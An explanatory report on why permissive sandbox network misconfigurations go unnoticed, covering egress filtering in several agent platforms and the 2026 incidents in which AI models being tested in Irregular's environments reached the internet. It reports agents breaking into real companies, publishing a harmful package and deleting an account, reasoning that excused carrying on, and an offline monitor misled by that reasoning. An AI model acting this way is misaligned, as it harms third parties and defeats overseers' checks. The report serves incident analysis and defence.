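# Why permissive misconfigurations in agent sandboxes go undetected

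## Network limits on AI agents, and why a missing limit causes no error

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps by running commands and using tools. People who run agents usually put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The network limit applies to egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. Without this limit, an agent can act on other people's computers, and an agent being tested can look up the answers.

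Egress filtering rules decide which outbound connections get through. If the rules are too strict, the agent's task fails and somebody fixes them, but if they are too loose, the task carries on as before and nothing in normal operation reveals the fault. A setting that mistakenly allows more access than its owner intended is called a permissive misconfiguration. Such settings have turned up in AI evaluations, coding tools, containers and cloud storage, and some stayed in place for years.

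### The path of one outbound request

The model usually runs outside the sandbox. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a trusted process called the runner exchanges messages with the model and has open internet access. Only the commands the model writes run inside the sandbox, which holds no key for accessing the model. An agent can therefore be cut off from the internet even though its model runs in a distant data centre.

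Suppose the model writes a command to install a Python package. Python's installer, pip, finds packages on a public index at pypi.org and downloads the files from another host, files.pythonhosted.org. In Claude Code, a coding agent whose sandbox Anthropic documents in detail, the request takes this route on a Linux machine:

1. The operating system starts pip in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. A direct connection to pypi.org would fail.
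2. Claude Code gives pip the address of a proxy, a service that makes outbound connections on the sandbox's behalf and can filter them. The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox.
3. pip sends the proxy the name of the host, pypi.org.
4. The proxy compares that name with a list of allowed domains and a list of denied ones. A host on neither list normally goes to the user or to an automatic reviewer for a decision. Under a stricter setting the proxy refuses it.
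5. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind it. It refuses a name that leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine.
6. The proxy connects to pypi.org and relays the data. By default it does not decrypt the traffic, so it can tell which host pip reached but not which file.

pip then repeats the steps for files.pythonhosted.org. If the proxy refuses a host, Claude Code puts the host's name in the command's result, where the model can read it. All this covers shell commands only. Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit it.

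E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, arranges the steps differently. The program inside the sandbox first looks up the name, by default through Google's public lookup server. A firewall then reads the hostname from the opening data of the connection. As a result, the firewall lets through all traffic to the lookup server, not just lookups. It also has to accept a connection before it can read the hostname, so a blocked connection can look open from inside the sandbox until no reply comes.

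### One package, three filters

If an evaluation's owner wants the agent to install Python packages and reach nothing else, the correct filter is an allowlist, which blocks every destination not listed. It needs two entries, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. METR uses this pair as an example.

If the filter leaves out the file host, it is too strict, and pip finds the package on the index but cannot download it. Mistakes like this are easy to make. In an early-2026 version of its *Network policies*, Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, gave a sample policy for package managers that allowed `*.pypi.org`. By the matching rules on the same page, that pattern covers subdomains but not pypi.org itself, so anyone who copied the sample should have discovered the mistake at the first `pip install`.

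The filter is too loose if it permits the two hosts and, by mistake, every other host as well. Docker's *Network policies* for cloud sandboxes, a separate page with the same title, describes one way this can happen. Users can choose a preset called Balanced, which permits a curated set of hosts, and one called Open, which permits all hosts. Open is on by default and the presets' permissions are combined, so a user who picks Balanced without turning Open off still permits every host.

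| | Correct filter | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The package installs | The install fails, often with the blocked host's name | The package installs |
| Task score | Reflects the agent's own work | Falls, perhaps to zero | The same, or higher if the agent finds help online |
| Error log | Empty, unless the agent tries another host | Refusals for the package host | Empty, whichever host the agent tries |
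| Operator | Nothing to fix | Failed runs to look into | Nothing to fix |

As long as the agent only installs its package, the correct filter and the loose one produce the same results. When the agent tries a host it should not reach, the correct filter logs a refusal and the loose one logs no error, so the loosest configuration logs the fewest errors.

A log of every request would contain evidence of a missing limit. Docker's early-2026 version kept such a log, listing both allowed and blocked requests. But an allowed request does not look like a fault, so someone has to compare the log with the intended destinations to notice the problem. On METR's platform, the widest network setting opens the whole internet. For several kinds of sandbox, this also removes the proxy and its request log.

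Researchers who study access control in ordinary software describe the same asymmetry. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) observes that systems that grant too much access behave normally, so nobody complains. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) draws on experience at several companies to report that excess permissions often go unnoticed until a permission review, an in-house attack exercise or a real incident. These are observations from practice, and all but one of the two papers' authors were at the University of California, San Diego.

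Xiang and colleagues also built a tool that compares which requests a web application accepts before and after a configuration change, and ran it on 193 public configurations. They found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of the configurations, and maintainers have so far confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities. One was in a software image with more than 10 million downloads, so heavy use had evidently not been enough to get it fixed.

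Misconfigurations that block legitimate access tend to lead to ones that allow too much. *Multiview* (2023), a paper by Shen, Shan and Zhou, explains that a legitimate user who is locked out wants access immediately, and most of the many ways an administrator can grant it are too permissive. In one case, the most popular answer on a help forum was to switch off the web server's access control. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many security misconfigurations to this kind of trial and error and to error messages that give too little information. Shen and colleagues cite a finding that the repair introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of real-world cases.

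In the researchers' experiment, 20 professionals and graduate students worked on five real access problems, and 44.0% of the fixes they made without the diagnostic tool were insecure, compared with 2.0% with it. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that complaints lead people to fix settings that are too strict, and that some of those fixes leave settings too loose, which will never produce a complaint. Unless someone checks for loose settings, a configuration that people keep repairing should become more permissive over time.

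### Defaults and failures

Three more terms describe how a system behaves when nobody has made a decision or when something breaks.

Default deny is a policy that blocks every connection not expressly permitted. A Hawk sandbox with no network settings, for example, can reach only the local name-lookup service and the other containers in its task. E2B instead gives every sandbox internet access until the user restricts it.

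A control is fail-open if it allows access when it is missing, broken or left unset. Claude Code's sandbox is fail-open in its standard configuration: if a required program is missing and the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it. A fail-closed control refuses access in the same circumstances. Claude Code becomes fail-closed when the user sets an option called `failIfUnavailable`, which makes the program exit at startup instead. (Products also disagree about what an allowlist with no entries means.)

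A system can have default deny without being fail-closed, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. A user might write a correct allowlist with default deny behind it, then start Claude Code on a machine where the sandbox cannot run, so that nothing enforces the policy. Conversely, a control that never fails open can enforce a rule that permits everything, such as one an engineer added to debug a failed install and forgot to remove.

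### The argument for fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the classic case for default deny. One of its eight design principles for controlling access to stored information is "fail-safe defaults", which means basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

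"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives two main reasons for denying access by default. First, designers of a large system will not think hard enough about every object, so it is safer if the neglected ones are closed. Second, a mistake in a scheme that grants permission tends to refuse access, which people quickly notice, while a mistake in a scheme that excludes access tends to allow it, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

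A case from Xiang and colleagues shows the difference. A website administrator added database files to the site, along with a rule that blocked public access to files ending in `.sql`. One file ended in `.sql.gz`, so the rule didn't cover it, and anyone could read a copy of the database, including administrators' account details. If the rule had instead listed the files that the public may read, forgetting an ending would have hidden a file that someone needed, and that person would have reported it.

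Under "economy of mechanism", another of the eight principles, Saltzer and Schroeder explain that ordinary use does not expose such mistakes because normal users seldom try paths they are not supposed to take. They conclude that finding unwanted paths requires line-by-line inspection, which only works on small, simple designs.

An agent that meets an obstacle may well try another route, so it is more likely than an office worker to come across an open one. But the connection then succeeds, so there is no error to reveal the fault.

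Leaving a destination off an allowlist blocks access, but an entry that is too broad allows access without an error, just as a gap in a list of exclusions does. Docker's early-2026 page warned that permitting github.com permits everything on that site, including whatever its users have uploaded, and that an agent could send data out the same way. E2B gives a similar warning about shared infrastructure, where permitting one hostname can open other destinations behind the same endpoint. Even the Balanced preset in Docker's *Local policy*, which denies access by default, has a broad baseline allowlist that includes package managers and code hosts. Since version 0.35.0 it has also included `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the address pattern for file storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where any Azure customer can put files.

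Wording can also mislead. Docker's early-2026 page used "allowlist mode" for the setting that permits all traffic except listed exceptions, the reverse of the usual meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in one of their eight principles that people make errors when they must translate their picture of the protection they want into a very different language. They offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules. Default deny removes one large class of silent mistakes, but somebody still has to check how much each entry lets through.

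### Mistake, permission and break-out

There are three ways an agent can end up somewhere on the internet where it should not be. Somebody may have left access open by mistake. Somebody may have granted access on purpose, and the agent then misused it. Or the agent may have broken through a working barrier, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the proxy software.

Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 show how easily readers could confuse accidental internet access with access granted on purpose. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises involving an environment run by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration. Days later AISI, the UK's AI Security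 Institute, reported that in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the agents did not break out of its sandboxes.

Which checks could have helped depends on how the agent got network access. In a connection test, someone inside the sandbox tries to reach a destination that the filter should block. This can expose a mistake before the first run. If the owner granted the access, the test won't reveal a problem because the connection is supposed to work, and only monitoring what the agent does with it will help. If an agent later breaks a working barrier, the test would still have passed beforehand.

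An over-broad allowlist is hard to classify as either a mistake or a deliberate permission. An owner who permits github.com so that an agent can fetch code has granted access to that site on purpose, but may never have considered that the answers to the test are there too. The entry is a permissive misconfiguration if it allows more than the owner intended, even though the filter is working exactly as configured.

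## An evaluation environment left connected to the internet: Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the US, tests AI models for leading developers before release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. Google confirmed the same in September. The environments should have had no internet connection, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told in their instructions that there was none.

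The exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text in a simulated network. In one task, described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the agent helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Its instructions name the fictional company and give the internal addresses where the agent should find it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) explains that developers switch off safeguards for such tests to measure raw capability. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the released versions, so containment depended heavily on the network boundary.

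### What was open

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration left the machines that Claude used in the exercises with live internet access. None of the companies has published the faulty setting. But a second report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), gives enough detail to show that the way out differed between exercises:

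- Claude Opus 4.7 worked in a container with a direct connection to the internet.
- An internal research model started behind a gateway. It could get online by routing its traffic through the target machines, which had internet access.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found the same path as the research model, in a different challenge.
- Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the internet.

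A connection test from Opus 4.7's container would have exposed the fault at once. The same test from the research model's starting point could well have shown no internet access, because the opening to the internet was one machine further on. Anthropic now says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped.

The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. They stated that there was no internet access, so an agent that believed this could assume that anything it reached was part of the exercise.

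### From the January run to the disclosures

| Developer | Model | When it ran | Runs or incidents | Made public (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | 1 run | September 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | 4 runs | July 30 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 1 run | July 30 |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | April 2026 or later | 1 run | July 30 |
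| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | Not given | August 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given | Not given | August 5 |
| Google | Gemini, version not named | May 2026 | 3 incidents | September 18 |

Claude got into an outside system in seven of Anthropic's runs, each of which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. More runs than that must have had an open connection, because most runs in these environments never left the simulation.

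Anthropic began reading its own transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had escaped a different test environment. Anthropic started on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, according to OpenAI (2026). By these accounts, Irregular, which built the environment, learned of the problem from a customer about six months after the earliest known incident.

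Meta also disclosed an incident later, on August 5, according to a letter to the company from US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the same environment issue Anthropic had already disclosed.

In early August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google, another affected client, confirmed three incidents on September 18, Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. An Irregular spokesperson then said the firm had contacted all relevant labs in late July. The blogger Simon Willison, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting,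 notes that Google knew about the incidents in July and disclosed them only when the newspaper contacted it.

### Why the runs looked normal

An open connection causes no error, and it made no visible difference for most of a run. Irregular says the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 of its roughly 2,070 actions on the intended target before it came across the real company.

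In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent left the simulation after something in the exercise stopped working for it. Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its target. The research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target off the network and tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software prevented that. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

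These were ordinary, visible failures that would normally prompt an engineer to investigate. But an agent that can work unattended for 10 hours or more encounters them first and may find a way around them. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The task was hacking, so anyone who had looked at the logs would have seen a lot of it. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to make, so an alarm does not show whether the model attacked the simulated company or a real one.

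The problem was harder to detect because the name Irregular had given the fictional company happened to match a real domain. At a glance, a log entry with that name would probably have looked like traffic to the intended target, and only a comparison with the exercise's internal addresses would have shown otherwise.

The division of labour between the labs and Irregular contributed to the problem. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations across several models, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Sabin of Axios reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on testing procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the "typically internet-enabled" evaluations to run. Each side probably assumed the other had settled network access, though neither has published its assumptions. The network access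 described in Anthropic's prompt differed from that in Irregular's environment, and apparently nobody compared the two.

### What happened to outside organisations

The agents mostly got in by basic means, such as weak passwords. Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from the real company that shared the fictional target's name and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one of the four runs it also deleted a user's account. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

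Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a live database.

OpenAI's model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company and changed its internal systems. Gemini got into three companies' systems.

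By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew of, and neither had detected anything. Several AI agents may have got into the systems of the company that was targeted because of its name. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Irregular says that different models targeted the company's domain and that the incident involved a few of Irregular's customers.

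PyPI's automated security removed the package in less than an hour. This seems to be the only case in the published accounts where a control caught something as it happened. But PyPI's systems could not detect that the package came from a test with a faulty network boundary, so the removal did not lead anyone to the open connection.

### Misunderstanding, misconfiguration or oversight

Anthropic describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration implies that the network was not set up as intended, whereas in a misunderstanding, Irregular may have set it up as intended while Anthropic believed otherwise. Axios had to correct the first version of *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models did not "escape" the environment, which was already connected to the internet.

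Irregular's statements mostly suggest that the internet access was a misconfiguration. It says access was "unintentionally made available", and it told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online. But it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it. OpenAI and Meta mention only misconfiguration.

If the internet connection was a mistake, Irregular could have caught it by testing every machine. If Irregular intended the connection, Anthropic had to check for it, since Anthropic had told its models that there was no internet.

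Irregular uses the phrase "human oversight" to explain how the fictional company's name came to match a real domain, a match it says it missed in its initial review because the domain was not widely known. The post gives far more space to the name than to why the network was open. Yet the name only determined which company some of the agents attacked. It played no part in the incidents involving Mythos 5, the research model or Opus 4.6, which all required the open connection.

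Irregular also says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, which states that each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The January run took place in another challenge, where the agent found the same way out as the research model. Irregular's description fits the shared name, which seems to account for the OpenAI and Google cases and one of Anthropic's, but the evidence suggests that the network access came from a fault in the environment that several scenarios shared.

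### The criticism of Irregular's account

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports several objections to Irregular's post from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey. Some of the objections fit what Irregular wrote better than others.

Woodward's first objection is that Irregular treats the disclosures as one underlying issue but also calls internet access a broader problem related to many incidents at multiple organisations. "Both cannot be true," he said. They can, because the first statement is about Irregular's customers, while the second can be read as covering the wider run of incidents that summer, including those at AISI, which did not involve Irregular. Woodward adds, more convincingly, that a shared root cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Irregular calls the disclosures "not materially separate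 incidents", but Claude broke into separate organisations.

Woodward also finds three explanations for the shared name: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. The first two can both be true, since a reviewer can miss an obscure domain. The third comes from Irregular's list of lessons, which warns that someone may register a matching domain after an exercise is built. Irregular doesn't claim that this happened here, and its remark about the initial review suggests that the domain already existed. If so, Woodward is right that Irregular's remedy, continually rechecking names, addresses a different problem, although a better check might also find a name that the first one missed.

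Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Woodward thinks this is probably true but potentially misleading, because the harm fell on third parties. That is a fair criticism of the statement's emphasis, but Irregular does say further down that models extracted credentials and reached a production database at the real domain.

Woodward's most important complaint is that the post lacks dates, named owners for the fixes and criteria for judging them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. This is nearly right. Irregular never gives the number of incidents, and its figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is no substitute without the number of simulations. Still, outsiders can check a few of its claims, and some do badly. The single scenario is one. Irregular also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from all relevant customers,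 yet The Record covered the post in August and Google did not comment until September 18. (Elsewhere in the post, Irregular says only that "some of the relevant parties" had time to finish their disclosures.)

The Record criticizes Irregular's post for not saying whether affected third parties had been notified, but the version on Irregular's website does say this, in two places.

Other specialists were blunter about the original mistake. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its services. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's source.

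### Operational failure or model failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It reasoned that the models had been told they had no internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. On this view, the network and the prompt caused the incidents, and correcting both would largely solve the problem.

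Anthropic revised this assessment in September. It now calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says the error also exposed a failure in the models themselves. It says the models' reasoning was biased, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

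The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed individual results from the model's run to separate copies of it, without the surrounding context, and the copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility more often but acted much as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

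Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator told the model so directly. A prompt that set out the scope might have prevented much of the harm, even with the connection open.

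The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, now looks partly like luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the instructions offered a legitimate way to give up, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that some of the recklessness came from not giving the model that option, which is another operational fault.

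Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In the revision, the open connection is therefore still a necessary cause, but the model also helped determine how much damage followed. This fits Google's case, in which, according to the company, Gemini ended each intrusion after determining that it had reached a real company's systems, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on. The difference between the models also counts against Irregular's view that the shared-name incident reveals nothing notable about any specific model's behaviour.

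The term "model failure" is disputed. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski respond to an Anthropic statement of August 31 and object to describing a model as "willing" to cause harm. They argue that people built the incentives and the model did what training had optimised it to do. Anthropic's September findings give this some support. The company had left tasks that reward a model for accepting failure out of Mythos 5's final training, and it now considers this a mistake. But it found no definitive root cause, and the biased reasoning it measured did not become more common as training went on. Even if Woodward and Rogoyski are right, separating model failures from network misconfigurations is useful in practice, because retraining a model and closing a network are different jobs.

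Better behaviour by the model would not necessarily have revealed the open connection. Gemini stopped in May, but none of the published accounts mentions a resulting alert. If an agent stops without notifying anyone, the network stays open and nobody sees the agent's explanation until they read the transcript. Biased reasoning may make the problem hard to spot even then, since a transcript in which the model keeps calling the internet a simulation can mislead a human or automated reader.

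Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR had published no findings from that investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate work and relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access during tests, but its announcement gave no publication date.

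## How the open connection was found in the transcripts

Anthropic found the open connection by going back through its transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, commands and results in each run. Before July, it generally checked only a sample of transcripts, using an automated review after the runs. Anthropic says it also monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time.

### The searches, July to September 2026

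The July review covered 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic could not study that many transcripts closely in the time available, so it used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent has some freedom to decide where to look. The search found six runs, which made up the three incidents disclosed on July 30.

The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August, while assembling material for METR's investigation, and found the January incident in it. Anthropic attributes the miss to the agentic search and to its own wish to disclose quickly. An agent that chooses which parts of an archive to read can skip some without triggering an error. The starting list of runs that could have reached the internet may also have contributed, because it relied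 on the list-maker's knowledge of the network, which was wrong.

During the same weeks, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Anthropic reports no case in which a model broke through its own sandbox to reach outside resources. The monitors did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", though none led to a compromise of outside systems. A search of transcripts can only find misconfigurations that a model used.

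After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, training environments, and the logs of helper agents that other agents had started. The scan had two stages:

1. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
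2. In the second stage, Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

A web address in a transcript is weak evidence of a connection, because a model can mention one without connecting to it. But the first stage searched for access instead of harm, and it did not depend on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. Searching for access should catch more open connections, because an agent can fetch a harmless page through one long before it attacks anybody, or without ever attacking.

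The scan found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but it gives little evidence about whether the scan would catch cases that transcript searches tend to miss, because such searches had already found all four. The scan was also inefficient, with the first stage flagging about 1.3 million transcripts for each of the seven known runs.

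Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it started its large transcript scan, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as necessary to find them. The article makes a better point about the law. Duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows of one, so a company that never searches its transcripts may have nothing to report.

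Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

Other evaluators have searched their own records on a smaller scale. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At the end of August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

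### The odds of finding a case by reading

Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations gives a rough idea of how much someone would have to read. Suppose the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. The chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts include at least one incident is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 transcripts has about a 10% chance of finding at least one case. The chance rises to about 63% with 10,000 transcripts, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. The true rate is lower than 1 in 10,000, so the actual chances are smaller.

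Anthropic's July figures suggest a similar rarity. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and a random sample of 10,000 from that collection would have included at least one of the six with a probability of about 36%. (The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 141,006 runs were not all advanced simulations of Irregular's.)

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent of each other, that the reviewer picks transcripts at random, and that the reviewer recognises an incident on reading it. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. If the reviewer recognises only half the incidents, the chance of finding at least one in 10,000 transcripts falls from 63% to 39%.

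A review of the transcripts would probably miss some incidents, because the runs were long and the incidents usually came late. The research model lost its target at action 486 and began breaking into neighbouring systems at about action 770. Mythos 5 was on the real internet by action 30 but did not publish its harmful package until about action 1,400. Someone who read only the opening of each transcript might have spotted Mythos 5's internet access, but would have seen nothing wrong in the research model's run.

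The legitimate attacks in the transcripts make an incident even harder to notice. Irregular compares the task to finding "a needle in a highly suspicious haystack". Irregular has an interest in making detection sound hard, but Anthropic's tests support the comparison. Anthropic ran the classifiers that protect its released models on the transcripts of three of the incidents. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

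The open connection was far more common than the incidents, since it was presumably present in every run in an affected environment, whether or not the agent used it. One connection test from the right machine could therefore have revealed it before the first run.

This also assumes that the fault is present every time the environment starts, and that the tester tries the machine with the opening, which was not always the one where the agent began. The first assumption is plausible because the January run and the research model's run used the same way out, at least three months apart. But the test would be worth doing even if the fault were intermittent. If it appeared in only one start out of ten, 29 tests would have a 95% chance of finding it, whereas a reader would need 30,000 transcripts.

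### What the agents wrote about their surroundings

Some of the agents noticed the open connection. When Opus 4.7 came across the company that shared its target's name, it wrote in its reasoning that the website was real and that it could reach the site from its workstation. Searching the transcripts for similar remarks would have revealed the open connection.

Mythos 5's statements about whether the internet was real were much less reliable. When it encountered the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated.

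The model was apparently capable of judging the command outputs more accurately. In Anthropic's comparison, separate instances of Mythos 5 shown each of the run's outputs in isolation judged 79% of them to be probably real, compared with about 1% for the original model.

The researchers got the second figure by classifying what the original model wrote during the run. The model described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question of whether they were real in 27%. It clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases.

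The comparison is imperfect because the separate instances had to answer a question about realism, whereas the original model commented on it only occasionally. This difference explains at most part of the gap. Even if the model had taken every output it didn't comment on to be real, its total would rise only to 28%.

The 79% figure also doesn't measure accuracy. Designers of these exercises try to make fake systems look real, so an instance that sees only one output may well mistake a fake system for a real one. Running the same test on outputs from a properly sealed exercise would show how often that happens.

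Anthropic describes the 1% as a share of all actions, but three of the run's roughly 1,880 actions is less than 0.2%, so the researchers apparently counted a subset of about 270. They also used AI graders to classify the model's reasoning and could not check every result by hand. Anthropic advises more caution with absolute rates from a single grader than with comparisons between conditions.

Even so, the gap is large, and the research model showed a smaller one. Separate instances judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself had said so for 31% during the run. That test covered only the period when the model was investigating whether the internet was real, which partly explains why it did better than Mythos 5.

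To simulate an engineer interrupting Mythos 5, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Its answers also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described them as private notes that the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%).

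Questioning the agent would not have been a dependable check either. It would have worked better with Opus 4.7, which said the company was real 89% of the time when asked, but the early version of Opus 4.6 never answered that it was probably attacking an unrelated third party.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also replayed the three July incidents, but not the January one, to see how its existing monitors would have reacted.

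| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Run flagged, probably only because the model put the harm into words |

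The classifiers would not have helped find the fault, although they look best in the table. The instructions, which describe an offensive exercise, already triggered them. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have stopped properly sealed runs too. Anthropic uses neither the classifiers nor auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because both flag too much.

Auto mode is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and Anthropic thinks this may be why it let through most of what the research model did. The exemption makes sense when an exercise is sealed, but otherwise auto mode can allow an attack on a real company as part of the exercise.

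The offline monitor, an AI model that reads the agent's reasoning along with its actions, failed on Mythos 5 for a different reason. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted on that basis. When the researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, commands and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

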